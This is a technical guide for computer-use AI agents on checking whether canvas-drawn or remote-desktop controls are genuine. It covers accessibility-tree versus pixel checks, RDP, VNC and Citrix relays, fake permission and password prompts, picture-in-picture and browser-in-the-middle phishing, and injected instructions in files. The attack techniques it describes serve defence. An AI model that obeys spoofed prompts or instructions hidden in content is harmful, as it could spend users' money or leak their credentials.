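Suppose the agent is about to press "Pay" on the form above. It reads the button's rectangle from the tree as 40, 248, 96, 36 (left, top, width, height). The display uses two screen pixels for each page pixel, so the agent doubles the numbers and crops the screenshot to 80, 496, 192, 72. It reads the text in the crop, using the methods in the later section on finding text in pixels, and compares it with the button's declared name. Then it reads the tree again. If the rectangle or name has changed, the agent discards the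 comparison and starts over.

What counts as a match depends on the control:

| Entry in the tree | What to crop | Text in the picture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| button "Pay" | the button's rectangle | Pay | match |
| button "Pay" | the button's rectangle | Cancel | stop |
| textbox "Amount": "120.00" | the field's rectangle, compared with the value | 1,200.00 | stop |
| checkbox "Save this payee" | the rectangle plus the space beside it | Save this payee | match |
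| button "Settings" | the button's rectangle | none, only a gear | no result from text |

The text box's rectangle contains the typed value, while its name, "Amount", is drawn next to it. A check that looked for the name inside the rectangle would fail on almost every form whose structure is accurate. A checkbox has the same problem, because its rectangle may cover only the small square.

A control's name may also differ from its visible text for good reason. A link that shows "Read more" may have the name "Read more about interest rates", so that it makes sense to someone who hears it on its own. W3C's accessibility guidelines require the name to contain the visible text, and an agent can reasonably use the same rule for routine clicks. The rule is too loose for payments and deletions, because a button that shows "Pay" would pass with the name "Pay later". For these, the agent should check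 that the name and visible text have the same words, ignoring only capitals and spacing.

Requiring an exact pixel match would be a mistake because it would often fail pages whose supplied structure matches what they draw. By design, the browser draws elements a little differently inside a canvas, leaving out spelling underlines and the user's theme colours.

The agent should also check the picture against the tree. It can remove every listed element's rectangle from the picture and read the text that remains, which the page has painted without a corresponding element. This text will mostly be harmless on a chart, but on a payment form, a painted line such as "Payments go to a new account from today" needs attention because it isn't in the tree.

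An agent that finds a mismatch between the drawing and the supplied structure can trigger a repaint, for example by scrolling slightly, which may correct a stale drawing, and then compare again. If the two still disagree, the agent should stop and report both readings to the user rather than pick the one it finds more plausible. The same person wrote both, and the agent can't tell from the disagreement which one describes what the button does.

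This check has considerable limitations. The most important is that the same author supplies both the drawing and the structure being compared, so a payment button that is both painted and named "Cancel" passes. The check catches careless apps and attackers who target only the drawing or only the structure, but it provides no evidence of provenance.

The check also depends on the rectangle used to crop the image. In a 3D scene, the app's author supplies this rectangle, and a tilted panel does not fill an upright crop, so the crop may include text from a neighbouring control. An agent that intends to click by coordinates can also use a browser automation tool to look up which element would receive a click at a given point. If that element is the button named "Pay", the agent at least knows where its click will go.

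Icons have no text to compare, so the agent has to identify the picture instead. An attacker may also choose colours or lettering that text-recognition software reads differently from a person. The page can also pass the check and then repaint just before the click. Clicking through the element's reference limits the damage because the click goes to the element that the agent compared, but it does not limit what the page's code does afterwards.

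### Going around the picture

Many canvas apps, like Google Docs, offer other ways to reach the same content. An agent that needs 2,000 rows of a spreadsheet can request them through the app's API, export the file, or call a tool that the page provides. These routes differ mainly in what the agent can tell about where the content came from.

A request to an application's API goes to a known address over an encrypted connection, so the agent has much stronger evidence of where the answer came from than a canvas can provide. But a collaborator or a stranger may have written the document that the service returns. The agent also can't use the API to confirm that the window on the screen shows the same document, or that the server has received edits made a moment ago. Using the API also needs its own permission, and an access token may cover every file in an account when the user only meant to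 let the agent work on the open one.

An exported file gives the agent structure without a connection to the service. An exported spreadsheet has cells, formulas and sheet names where the canvas had only pixels. The file itself is weak evidence of where it came from, because anyone can edit the author's name in its properties. Unless it has a digital signature, the agent has to rely on knowing where it obtained the file. An export is a copy from one moment, and it often contains more than the screen did, such as hidden rows, comments and earlier revisions. An attacker can put instructions for the agent in any of these, and the user would be unlikely to notice them. Spreadsheet files commonly store the last calculated result next to each formula, and that result may be out of date if a program changed the inputs without recalculating.

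WebMCP applies the idea of MCP to webpages by letting a page offer functions that an agent can call, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. The website ics.media is taking part in Chrome's trial of WebMCP, and agents can use its functions to find and read articles. In a canvas drawing app, an agent could call a function that adds a rectangle with given corners instead of taking a screenshot, dragging and taking a second screenshot.

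The browser can identify which page registered a WebMCP tool, so an agent can tell a bank's tool from one on an unfamiliar site. Everything else about the tool comes from the page's author, as a button's label does. A tool named "cancel_order" can place an order and then return text saying the order was cancelled. For an action that matters, the agent should confirm the result somewhere the page does not control. After paying the invoice, for instance, it could check the bank's own records for a payment of 120.00 to the payee the user named.

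## Getting structure from inside a remote desktop

A program's accessibility tree normally stays on the guest, but some remote desktop connections send a little structure along with the picture. Getting the names and positions of individual controls requires running a component on the guest that reads the tree and passes it on.

Suppose an accounting program runs on a guest. The agent clicks "Pay" on an invoice, and a dialog titled "Confirm payment" opens with the text "Pay 120.00 to Harbour Supplies?" and two buttons, "Pay" and "Cancel". The connection and the software running on the guest determine how much of this the agent receives as structure.

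### What VNC sends

VNC uses the Remote Framebuffer (RFB) protocol. Richardson and Levine (2011), in *The Remote Framebuffer Protocol*, explain that its display side has a single drawing operation, which puts a rectangle of pixels at a given position. When the dialog opens, the server sends the pixels that changed. The rectangle may cover exactly the dialog or a larger area, so its edges don't reliably show where the dialog is. RFB works with any operating system and program because the server only has to copy pixels, but the protocol has no field for a button's name.

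The specification defines only three other messages from the server to the client. One sets colours, one rings a bell, and one passes on text copied on the guest. When the connection starts, the server also sends the size of the screen and a name for the desktop.

An agent could get a few clues from this data if its VNC client made them available. The client can request the mouse pointer's shape as a separate image, and a pointer that turns into a text cursor suggests a text field. When a window moves or its contents scroll, the server can send an instruction to copy pixels the client already has to a new position, and this instruction shows how far the content moved. A webpage can fake both clues because it can change the pointer's shape and move its own content.

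An agent can copy text instead of reading it from the picture. For example, it can click an invoice's amount field, press Ctrl+A and Ctrl+C, and receive "120.00" as characters. Pressing Ctrl+C in a standard Windows message box copies its title, text and button names, though custom dialogs usually don't support this. Copying replaces whatever was on the guest's clipboard. RFB's clipboard message also supports only Latin-1, a Western European character set with no euro sign.

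Developers can extend RFB through "pseudo-encodings", which let a server send arbitrary data to a client that supports them. Richardson and Levine define two, for the pointer's shape and for changes in screen size. A pseudo-encoding for accessibility data would work only if both the server and the client supported it. RFB also doesn't protect the data from tampering, so unless the session runs over an encrypted connection such as SSH, someone on the network could change the amount shown in the picture.

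### What RDP adds in RemoteApp mode

RDP sends graphics too, but the same connection can also carry virtual channels for other data. In an ordinary session, the client shows the guest's whole desktop in one window. RDP's RemoteApp mode instead shows individual remote programs as though they were local. According to Microsoft's *1.3 Overview*, the introduction to the RemoteApp specification, the client creates a local window for each window on the server, copies its appearance, and sends the user's input back. RemoteApp support is optional, and the client and server negotiate it when they connect.

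For an agent, RemoteApp divides one large opaque region into several smaller ones. The server sends a description of each window when the window appears and again when one of its properties changes. Microsoft's *2.2.1.3.1.2.1 New or Existing Window* lists the fields:

| Fields | What they tell an agent about the dialog | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| OwnerWindowId, RootParentHandle | Which window owns it, and which top-level window it belongs to | Which program runs either window |
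| Style, ExtendedStyle | What kind of frame it has, and whether the whole window is disabled | Whether "Pay" is disabled |
| ShowState | Whether it is hidden, minimised, maximised or at its normal size | Whether its contents have loaded |
| TitleInfo | Its title, "Confirm payment" | The question, the payee and the amount |
| Window offsets, width, height and rectangles | Its outer position, size and shape | Where the buttons are |
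| Client area offsets, width and height | Where the contents begin inside the frame | What the contents are |
| Visible offsets and rectangles | Which parts of it are visible | What is in those parts |
| Resize margins, taskbar, toolbar, stacking and rendering fields | How the client should resize, group, dock, order or draw the window | Anything about its contents |

Microsoft's *2.2.1.3.3.2.1 Actively Monitored Desktop* defines a separate message that gives the active window and the order in which the windows overlap, but does not identify which control has keyboard focus.

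With these fields, an agent could learn that a small window titled "Confirm payment" has opened at a certain position, belongs to the accounting program's main window and is now active. If the main window becomes disabled at the same moment, the dialog probably blocks it until someone answers. The agent still has to read "120.00" and find "Pay" in the pixels, but it has a smaller area to search.

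Like a title, an owner is weak evidence of a window's origin, because Windows lets a program name another program's window as the owner of its own. The process behind the window is better evidence. A RemoteApp client can ask the server for it with the message defined in Microsoft's *2.2.2.6.5 Client Get Application ID PDU*, but the server may ignore the request. One form of the reply, defined in *2.2.2.8.2 Server Get Application ID Extended Response PDU*, contains the process ID and the name of the program file. The reply contains no digital signature, so a hostile program could give its own file the name of a trusted one.

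A password prompt that a webpage draws inside the guest's browser is not a window, so the server sends no description of it. Many programs draw their genuine dialogs the same way, so a missing description is a warning sign only when the genuine dialog would have had its own window.

Most agents can't read all of this. An agent on the client's machine can see the local copies of the windows, with their titles and positions, but the local operating system presumably records the RDP client as the program that created them. To get the owners and process names, the agent would need an RDP client that exposes the RDP messages.

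### The same button, local and remote

UiPath makes software that automates office work by finding controls and operating them. It identifies a control by a selector, a short description of the window and the control within it. UiPath's *About Automating Citrix Technologies* gives the selector for the same control in Windows Calculator, first on the local machine and then through Citrix, a widely used system for running programs on a server and displaying them elsewhere:

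```
<wnd app='win32calc.exe' cls='CalcFrame' title='Calculator' />
<wnd ctrlid='137' />

<wnd app='win32calc.exe' cls='CalcFrame' isremoteapp='1' title='Calculator' />
<wnd ctrlid='137' />
```

The two differ only in the attribute `isremoteapp`, which the software adds automatically. Calculator's window and control have the same identifiers in both cases, so the structure exists on the server even when the client shows only a picture. UiPath can retrieve it because part of its software runs on the server.

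Blind users reached the same conclusion more than twenty years ago. Chong (2005), in *Clarification from Curtis Chong's Email Basket*, wrote that a screen reader could make Citrix programs accessible only if someone installed a copy of it on the server. Doug Geoffray, whose company made the screen reader Window-Eyes, explained in a reply that Citrix sent images and not the underlying data. Chong worried that employers would refuse to put extra software on a critical server. He also understood from Microsoft that the server component might become unnecessary within a couple of years, but current screen readers still use one.

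### How screen readers relay their output

Freedom Scientific's *Using JAWS, ZoomText, and Fusion with Remote Access Software* recommends installing JAWS, a commercial screen reader for Windows, on both the guest and the client. The copy on the guest reads the programs there and sends its output through a virtual channel to the copy on the client, which produces speech and braille. This works over RDP, Citrix, VMware Horizon and Amazon WorkSpaces. If only the guest has JAWS, braille doesn't work and speech arrives as ordinary audio, which an agent would have to transcribe.

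nvdaaddons' *RDAccess* is a free add-on that does the same for NVDA, an open-source screen reader, over RDP, Citrix and VMware Horizon. The client's own speech synthesiser speaks the output, so the channel must carry text or something close to it.

On RDP, such a relay can use a dynamic virtual channel. According to *Microsoft announcing RDP dynamic virtual channel plugin samples*, a forum copy of Microsoft's description, the RDP client loads a plug-in, and an ordinary Windows program inside the remote session opens the channel. The only address the plug-in and the program need is an agreed channel name.

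When the payment dialog opens, a screen reader might announce "Confirm payment, dialog, Pay 120.00 to Harbour Supplies?, Pay, button". Unlike RemoteApp's window fields, this includes the question and the focused button's name and role. It omits the button's position. It also doesn't mention "Cancel" until the focus moves there, so the agent would have to press Tab and collect one announcement at a time, as it would in Google Docs. A developer would also need to write a substitute for the speech or braille driver, because both products' output is meant for a person.

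Windows shows sign-in screens and many requests for administrator approval on a secure desktop, which it isolates from ordinary programs. RDAccess can relay speech and braille from the secure desktop, but only after someone with administrator rights makes the add-on available there.

### Relaying element data with UiPath Remote Runtime

UiPath's Remote Runtime relays data about individual elements instead of speech. It runs on the guest, and a matching extension runs on the client. When an automation clicks "Pay", the command travels in three steps:

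1. UiPath's robot, the program that carries out the automation, sends the command to the extension on the client.
2. The extension forwards it through a virtual channel to the Remote Runtime.
3. The Remote Runtime selects a driver that matches the version of the automation, and the driver finds the control on the guest.

Each action transfers around 3 KB, far less than a typical screenshot. UiPath supports the same four remote systems as JAWS, and says that automation on them no longer needs text recognition or image matching to identify controls. This works only for controls that the guest's programs expose, so a dialog painted on a canvas would remain opaque.

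Installing the Remote Runtime requires administrator rights on the guest, and the user has to log off and back on. The runtime must also include a driver version that the automation uses. If it doesn't, UiPath reports an incompatibility and generates no selectors. An agent that can no longer get selectors after an update should therefore check the versions before it falls back to screenshots. When the connection passes through several remote machines, each machine needs its own copy of the runtime.

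Citrix adds another obstacle. Since version 2109 of Citrix Virtual Apps and Desktops, it has blocked all custom virtual channels by default. An administrator can allow UiPath's with this entry:

```
UIPCTX,C:\Program Files (x86)\UiPath\RemoteRuntime\UiPathRemoteRuntime.exe
```

The entry names one channel and the one program that may use it. The list also blocks RDAccess, whose developers have not tested an entry for its channel and suggest turning the list off. That would also allow channels from any other software on the guest, so an administrator who wants NVDA to work would do better to test a specific entry first.

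### Cloud desktops for agents

Amazon and Microsoft now rent out desktops for agents to use. In both services, the provider's own software already runs on the remote machine, so the provider could send the accessibility tree as easily as an image of the screen, but only Microsoft's service includes a tool for this.

AWS's *Modernize your workflows* announced a preview of Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents in May 2026. An agent could click, type, scroll and take screenshots, which the customer could store for later review. AWS promoted the service as requiring no changes to the application. According to AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents* (2026), the full release on 30 June added MCP tool forwarding, a live view that lets operators revoke an agent's access during a session, and support for agents that work under a company's existing Windows accounts.

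AWS's *WorkSpaces Applications MCP server* lists the built-in tools. Every mouse tool takes coordinates. An agent limited to these tools can observe the desktop only through screenshots, which leave out the mouse pointer unless the agent asks for it.

Tool forwarding can change that. Whoever prepares the guest's disk image installs an MCP server on it and names the server in a configuration file. For an invented program that reads the Windows accessibility tree, the file would look like this:

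```
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "uitree": {
      "command": "C:/Tools/uitree.exe"
    }
  }
}
```

If the program offers a tool called `read_window`, the agent sees it as `forwarded___uitree___read_window`. AWS's own tools begin with `agentaccess___`, so the agent can tell which results come from software the customer installed. The program runs with the rights of the session's user, and AWS cancels any call that takes longer than five seconds. A tool that reads one window, or only a few levels of it, is more likely to finish in time than one that reads the whole desktop. The program also has to communicate through its standard input and output. Cua's *MCP Tools (Windows)* documents a desktop driver with 57 tools that does this, but anyone using it here would have to test its slower calls against the time limit.

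Windows 365 for Agents needs no such addition. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents MCP server reference* lists tools for the desktop, for the Edge browser and for Windows UI Automation, the interface through which Windows programs expose their accessibility trees. For the payment dialog, the tree might contain these entries:

```
{"role": "Window", "name": "Confirm payment", "value": "",
 "x": 480, "y": 260, "width": 320, "height": 160, "children": [
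  {"role": "Text", "name": "Pay 120.00 to Harbour Supplies?", "value": "",
   "x": 500, "y": 310, "width": 280, "height": 20, "children": []},
  {"role": "Button", "name": "Pay", "value": "",
   "x": 580, "y": 370, "width": 90, "height": 30, "children": []},
  {"role": "Button", "name": "Cancel", "value": "",
   "x": 690, "y": 370, "width": 90, "height": 30, "children": []}]}
```

These positions use the same coordinates as the screenshots, so the agent can compare a button's name with its picture, as it would on a canvas. But the entries have no field for state, so the agent must look at the screenshot to see whether the "Pay" button is greyed out.

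The tool reads only the foreground window, by default to a depth of three levels and returning at most 500 elements. A window whose buttons are on the fifth level could therefore look empty. The agent can raise the limits to ten levels and 2,000 elements before it concludes that the structure is missing.

Another tool lists each open window with its process name and a number called a handle. The agent can pass that handle to a search tool to look for a "Pay" button in that window alone, which tells it which process the button belongs to. In Edge, the agent can also read the address of each tab and get a page's accessibility tree with references for clicking. When the agent clicks by reference, the service first checks that no other element covers the target.

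Microsoft's post *Windows 365 for Agents* (January 2026) criticises older automation for relying on element selectors that break when an interface changes, and proposes agents that interpret the screen visually instead. The criticism is fair for selectors saved months earlier, but it applies much less to an agent that reads the current element tree at every step and chooses from it. The service now offers tools for doing this.

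Microsoft's service has also moved past its preview. Collab365 (2026) reports that Microsoft announced general availability at its Build conference, as part of its Agent 365 product. Microsoft at first described browser and accessibility tools as "available or planned", but a newer version of the same page, *W365 for Agents API overview*, lists them without that qualification and has dropped the preview notice. A person can watch a session and take over the mouse and keyboard, for example to answer the payment dialog.

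### Choosing a method by who administers the guest

An agent that can click inside a remote desktop may also be able to run an installer there. It should not install a relay on someone else's machine without the administrator's permission, because the relay can read whatever the user's programs expose.

| Who administers the guest | Method | What the agent gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
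| The person or company running the agent | An accessibility tool on the guest, Windows 365 for Agents, or WorkSpaces with a forwarded tool | Element trees, and process names and web addresses if the tools report them | Structure for canvas apps and games on the guest |
| An IT department that will install software | UiPath Remote Runtime, with an allow-list entry on Citrix | Data about individual elements | The same |
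| An IT department that already supports JAWS or NVDA | The screen reader's relay, with a custom driver on the client | Text for one control at a time | Positions and an overview of the window |
| An IT department that offers single programs through RemoteApp | An RDP client that exposes the window messages | Titles, owners, positions and perhaps process names | Everything inside a window |
| A customer or supplier who will install nothing | The ordinary VNC or RDP picture | Pixels and, if allowed, copied text | Windows and controls |
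| Someone the user has no reason to trust | Any of these | Data that the guest's administrator may have forged | Evidence of where anything came from |

Where several rows apply, the agent can combine them. It might use UiPath's data for ordinary programs and screenshots for a map or a drawing. Asking an administrator for a relay takes little effort, and the user also learns from the answer who controls the machine.

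### How much relayed structure proves

Relayed structure is most useful when the guest hasn't been compromised and the attacker controls only a webpage or document on it. For example, if a page in the guest's browser uses ordinary page elements to imitate a Windows password prompt, the guest's accessibility tree lists the password box under the page's address, so the agent can tell that the prompt didn't come from Windows.

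If the agent sees a password prompt and the relay returns no structure for it, the agent can't tell whether the prompt is genuine. A genuine administrator prompt on the secure desktop may have no readable structure, because Windows blocks ordinary programs from accessing that desktop, and a forged prompt on a canvas has none either.

Malware running under the user's account can do more. It can open a real window, give it any title and run from a file with a trusted program's name. Windows 365 for Agents reports each window's process name, but not a path or signature that would expose the impostor. A forwarded tool in WorkSpaces runs with the same rights as the user's other programs, so malware may be able to interfere with it. On RDP, the channel name is the only address, so a hostile program might open a relay's channel before the relay does and send fake elements. Citrix's allow list makes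 this harder because it ties the channel to a program in a folder that normally only administrators can change.

If an attacker has administrator rights on the guest, none of its data can be trusted. The attacker can change the accessibility tree, window messages, process names and screenshots together, so comparing a button's name with its pixels would find no mismatch. Encryption doesn't help, because it only shows that the data wasn't changed after leaving the guest, which the attacker controls. If the connection passes through several machines, the same applies to each one that handles the data.

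The agent should therefore check a payment against the bank's records from another machine. The operator can also limit how long a compromise lasts. In WorkSpaces, an agent can end its session in a way that shuts down the underlying machine, so malware from one task should not still be running in the next. This protection is weaker if the disk image is infected or the operator saves Windows settings between sessions.

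## Using the owner and edges of an opaque region to judge what is drawn inside it

An agent often has no parallel structure or relay to consult, but even an empty node gives the rectangle that the opaque region occupies and the window, process or web frame that owns it. The program that paints the region controls every pixel inside it but can't forge its bounds or owner, provided the agent reads them from the right place. The agent can use them to rule out some fake prompts, however realistic they look.

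### Reading the owner and the rectangle

An agent needs to know which web frame owns a canvas on a webpage. The operating system can only report that the pixels belong to the browser's process, which is also true of the address bar and of a fake prompt painted on the page. But Chrome's DevTools protocol, which many automation tools use to control the browser, gives each frame's address, parent frame and security origin, according to a copy of the protocol in the source code of Cobalt, another Google project. An origin is the scheme, host name and port of an address, such as https://maps.example.

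For a game or other desktop program, the agent needs to identify the window and the process that owns it. On macOS, the window list always includes each window's bounds and its owner's process ID, according to Apple's *Required Window List Keys*.

On Windows, an agent should use a window's handle to get its rectangle and process ID from the system rather than reading them from the accessibility tree. The system normally fills in both values there, but Microsoft's *Server-Side UI Automation Provider Implementation* explains that a program can supply its own accessibility code and override such values. A hostile game might then report a smaller region than the one it paints.

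A program can move or resize its window at any time, but the system updates its record to match. The process ID shows only which running program owns the window, not who made that program.

### The ownership rule and its premises

Whatever is painted wholly inside an opaque region comes from the region's owner, so it can't be a prompt of the local browser or operating system. This ownership rule depends on five premises:

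1. The browser or operating system supplied the owner and the rectangle.
2. The owner can paint only inside that rectangle, and nobody else can paint on the same surface.
3. No other window or page element covers the place where the prompt appears.
4. The screenshot and the rectangle describe the same moment and use the same coordinates.
5. The local browser and operating system draw their prompts on surfaces of their own, never on a page's canvas or in another program's picture.

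The first four premises together mean that the owner put the prompt's pixels inside the region. The fifth means that neither the browser nor the operating system would put a prompt there, so the prompt is not theirs. The rule can't show that a prompt is genuine, because a prompt outside the region could come from any other program.

The third premise probably fails most often, and a region's rectangle doesn't show whether it holds. According to Microsoft's *Automation Element Property Identifiers*, an element's rectangle may include points that other elements obscure, and the property that marks an element as off-screen ignores other windows, so the agent has to check what is in front. On macOS, it can list all windows above a given one, as Apple's *CGWindowListCopyWindowInfo* describes, and compare their rectangles with the prompt's. On a webpage, the agent also has to check for ordinary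 page elements over the canvas.

### Two permission boxes

Suppose a browser fills a screen 1,280 pixels wide and 800 high. Its tabs and address bar take up the top 120 pixels, and a map painted on a canvas fills the rest, from (0, 120) to (1280, 800). A box then appears with the text "maps.example wants to know your location" and the buttons "Allow" and "Block". The box lies entirely inside the canvas if its left edge is at least 0, its top edge at least 120, its right edge at most 1280 and its bottom edge at most 800.

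| Box | What is in front of the canvas there | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| (40, 160) to (360, 300), inside | Nothing | The page painted the box, so it is not a browser prompt |
| (40, 160) to (360, 300), inside | A window owned by the browser | The canvas did not paint it. It may be a genuine prompt or a small pop-up page |
| (40, 160) to (360, 300), inside | A window owned by another program | That program drew it |
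| (40, 96) to (360, 236), crossing the top edge | Not yet checked | The canvas did not paint the top 24 rows, so something else drew at least part of it |

Clicking "Allow" gives the site no access to the user's location if the page painted the box. *Security Considerations for Browser UI*, Chromium's guidance for interface designers, makes this point about fake permission prompts in general. Sites still have a reason to paint them, according to *The Line of Death* (2017), a post on browser engineer Eric Lawrence's blog, text/plain. A site can't ask again after the user clicks "Block" on a real prompt, but it can keep showing a fake one and bring up the real prompt as soon as the user clicks "Allow". An agent should therefore not treat clicking "Allow" on the fake prompt as a decision to accept the real one. A painted password box, like the painted card field in the payment form, does more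 direct harm.

The box that crosses the edge could be the browser's prompt or another program's window. The agent may also have misjudged where the box begins, since a page can paint a box up to its own top edge in the toolbar's colour, making the two look like one object. The agent needs the window list to distinguish these cases.

In this example, the top of the canvas is also the top of the page. If the canvas started at y = 200, with ordinary page content above it, the page could draw a box across that edge by laying an HTML element over both the canvas and the content. The agent therefore has to use the edges of the whole page, not those of the canvas, to tell a box drawn by the page from one drawn by the browser.

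The coordinates also have to be in the same units. On a display with two screen pixels for each page pixel, the second box starts at y = 192 in the screenshot and the canvas starts at y = 240. An agent that compares 192 with the canvas's unconverted page coordinate, 120, would wrongly place the box inside the canvas.

### The line of death and picture-in-picture attacks

Browser designers call the boundary between the browser's own controls and the page the "line of death". The browser draws what is above it, and the site controls everything below it. Some of Chrome's prompts used to include a small arrow that crossed the line, because a page's markup can't cross it.

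Genuine prompts don't always cross the line, though. When Lawrence wrote the post, Chrome's site information box overlapped the line, but the permission box only touched it from below. In the map example, that permission box would start at y = 120 and lie wholly inside the canvas's rectangle, so an agent that relied only on the coordinates would reject a genuine prompt. Chromium still allows this placement, since it asks designers to put trusted interface elements above the line or at least anchor them to it or have them overlap it.

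Browser extensions are another exception, because they usually display their interfaces over the page. Anliker, Lain and Capkun, in *Phishing Attacks against Password Manager Browser Extensions*, imitated locked password managers on a website in a phishing simulation with 29,800 participants. They detected over 400 installations of the password managers they studied, and more than 30% of those users entered their master password. An agent that sees a password manager's prompt over a page shouldn't rely on its position or appearance alone to decide whether it is genuine.

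The site also supplies some of what appears above the line, such as the tab's title. The domain name in the address bar is more reliable, but the bar is also a text field, and text/plain describes how a user can drop a different address into it without the browser going there. An agent should therefore take the address from the browser's frame record rather than from a screenshot.

In a picture-in-picture attack, a page draws an entire browser window inside its content area, complete with a fake address bar and padlock. In *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007) asked 27 people to classify 12 websites as fraudulent or legitimate. The fake windows were as effective as the best other phishing technique in the study. Lawrence also recalls that a financial company's information security department passed around a screenshot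 of such an attack without anyone there recognising it. Lawrence recognised it only because the real window was in the style of Windows Vista and the fake one was in the style of Windows XP.

Researchers still use the attack as an example. Kasenurm (2025), in *Web eID Authentication Window Spoofing Proof-of-Concept*, applied it to the window of a widely used electronic identity system.

An agent can use the ownership rule to detect this attack without any such clue. If the system lists one browser window and the agent sees a second address bar at y = 300, inside that window's page, the page drew it. An agent that has only a screenshot must look for a flaw in the picture, as the people in the study did.

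### A desktop inside a window

Suppose an agent is using a guest through RDP when a Windows login prompt appears inside the client's window. The local system records the RDP client as the window's owner. If nothing is in front of the window, the prompt didn't come from the local copy of Windows, and the agent should not enter the local user's password. But the client only copies what the guest displays, so the prompt may well be a genuine request from the guest's copy of Windows, for instance because its screen locked after inactivity.

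To find out, the agent has to apply the rule again with the guest's windows and coordinates. Suppose the client shows the guest's desktop at full size, starting at (200, 150) on the local screen, and the prompt runs from (520, 400) to (900, 640). Subtracting the offset puts the prompt at (320, 250) to (700, 490) on the guest. If a page in the guest's browser occupies (0, 110) to (1024, 728), the prompt lies wholly inside it. If no other window or page element on the guest covers that area, the page painted the prompt.

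That second step requires the guest's window list, which the agent can get only through a relay or a tool on the guest, or in part from RemoteApp's window messages. Without any of these sources, the agent would have to estimate the edges of the guest's browser from the picture, and a hostile page can paint false edges. The agent could then use information from the local computer only to rule out possible owners of the prompt. If the guest is displaying another remote desktop, the agent needs the same evidence from that machine.

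The RDP client may also ask for a password before it connects. This prompt appears in a window on the local machine, so the agent can check the window's owner in the usual way.

### Phishing pages that stream a real browser

Some phishing pages use a remote desktop to carry out the attack. MITRE, a US organisation that catalogues attack methods, calls this "browser in the middle". The victim's browser opens a page that displays a second browser, which runs on the attacker's machine. Anything the victim types or clicks takes effect on that machine, where the attacker can record passwords and use the logged-in session.

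The picture shown in a browser-in-the-middle attack can be completely accurate. Brown, Astranova and colleagues explain in *BitM Up! Session Stealing in Seconds Using the Browser-in-the-Middle Technique* (2025) that the attacker's browser loads the legitimate site, which makes the attack very hard for a victim to recognise. An agent that compared the login page with a stored image of the real one might find no difference.

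cside's *Inside a Live, Real-Time Google Credential-Phishing Kit* (2026) describes an active attack in which a page displayed images from a remote browser showing Google's sign-in form, while the local browser's address bar showed an unrelated origin. An agent that reads the frame's origin before typing a password would know that Google didn't supply this page, however accurate the form was.

Hardware security keys make the same comparison automatically. The user's browser ties each response to the origin that requested it, so a response made for the attacker's page doesn't work on the real site. Brown and colleagues add that this protection fails if the user's device is compromised.

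Related attacks are now available as a service. Krebs on Security (2026) describes one that loads the real login page on the attacker's server and relays the user's input to it. The service forwards the site's responses instead of streaming images, so the page may have an ordinary accessibility tree, but its origin is still not the real site's.

### Pictures of controls in videos and shared screens

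A button shown in a video is only a picture. The page or program playing the video owns the region, so a click on the button goes to the player and might pause it. The page can also put an invisible link over the video, and then the click does whatever the page's author chose. The player's own controls, such as the volume slider, do respond to clicks.

In a video call, a colleague's shared screen may show a real "Pay" button. Clicking the button in the video doesn't press it unless the calling program lets participants control the shared computer, in which case the agent is in effect using a remote desktop. Clicking "Pay" would then spend money from the colleague's account, or from whichever account is open there, so the agent needs the colleague's permission as well as the user's.

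The same applies to warnings. If a colleague's shared screen shows a low disk space warning, the warning may be true of the colleague's computer, but it is not a reason to delete files on the user's.

### Owners and authors

The process that owns a region is responsible for its pixels but may not have written the content they show. A game that shows adverts paints them in its own window, so the system attributes an advert saying "Your account is locked, sign in here" to the game's process. Ownership shows that the warning isn't from Windows, but not whether it came from the game's developer or an advertiser. Some game stores and chat programs also load code into a game to draw their messages over it, so the owner isn't always the only program that can paint on its surface.

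An advert in its own web frame is easier to identify than one drawn on a canvas with other content, because the browser records a separate origin for the frame but not for part of a canvas. A shared whiteboard has the same problem, since one canvas may contain the app's toolbar, the user's notes and a stranger's drawing of a button.

Even on ordinary webpages, an agent can't judge content by its origin alone, because a single origin may serve the operator's text, user reviews and private messages on one page, and only the operator knows which is which (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Their security system for browser agents, *SPIDES*, asks operators to label page elements with whether the content is trustworthy and who may read it, then limits what an agent may do after reading untrusted content.

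The researchers compared SPIDES with SOPGuard, which asks the user for approval when an agent sends data from one origin to another. The test used 28 linked websites and 56 attacks, under the pessimistic assumption that an attacker controls the model's output as soon as the model reads untrusted content. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model, and none succeeded against SPIDES. Missing labels explain only part of this gap, because SOPGuard also doesn't check actions that stay within one site.

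The agents in this test read accessibility trees. Labels of this kind would be much less precise on a canvas, because a canvas with no elements inside it is a single element and can have only one label. SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trustworthy, so the operator of a game with adverts would have to mark the whole canvas as untrusted. An agent that has no labels to use should also treat the whole canvas as untrusted whenever it might contain other people's content.

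### Full-screen mode

In full-screen mode, the page in the map example would fill the whole screen, from (0, 0) to (1280, 800), and no box could cross its edges. WHATWG's *Fullscreen API* warns that a site could use this to recreate the browser or even the operating system. It asks browsers to make users aware that something is in full screen and to provide a way out that always works. Chromium's *Chrome Fullscreen Security FAQ* accepts that full screen inherently lets a site control every pixel. Chromium's developers are focusing on a better notice and on showing the browser's own interface at sensitive moments.

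The ownership rule still works in full screen if the agent has the window list. If no other window is in front of the page, the page painted everything on the screen, including any taskbar or password prompt. Judging a prompt is much harder for an agent that has only screenshots, because genuine and painted system prompts both appear inside the same rectangle. The agent would have to leave full screen first, which is one of the active tests in the section on testing whether a drawn dialog or button is genuine.

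Pressing Esc does not always exit full screen. Games and remote desktops can ask the browser to pass them keys it would normally handle itself, and browsers that allow this for Esc require a long press to exit. A hostile page could respond to a short press by drawing what looks like an ordinary browser window. On Windows, no page can intercept Ctrl+Alt+Del.

The owner can also change without the agent noticing. Farre (2026) reported a case in which an embedded frame puts a video in full screen and the surrounding page then hides that frame. The page's own content appears instead and looks as if it belongs to the frame. An agent should check again which frame is visible after any change to full screen.

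Other interfaces have the same weakness. text/plain notes that phones have too little space for an area that apps can't imitate, and that web apps installed through Microsoft Edge can control nearly every pixel of their windows.

### Overlapping windows and cropped screenshots

Checking the window list once may not be enough. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* describes an attack in which another program raises a window over the browser after the agent takes its screenshot. The agent should therefore read the list again just before it clicks.

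 In the example from this 2026 paper, the screenshot showed only an ordinary checkout form, because the attacker's window was still hidden.

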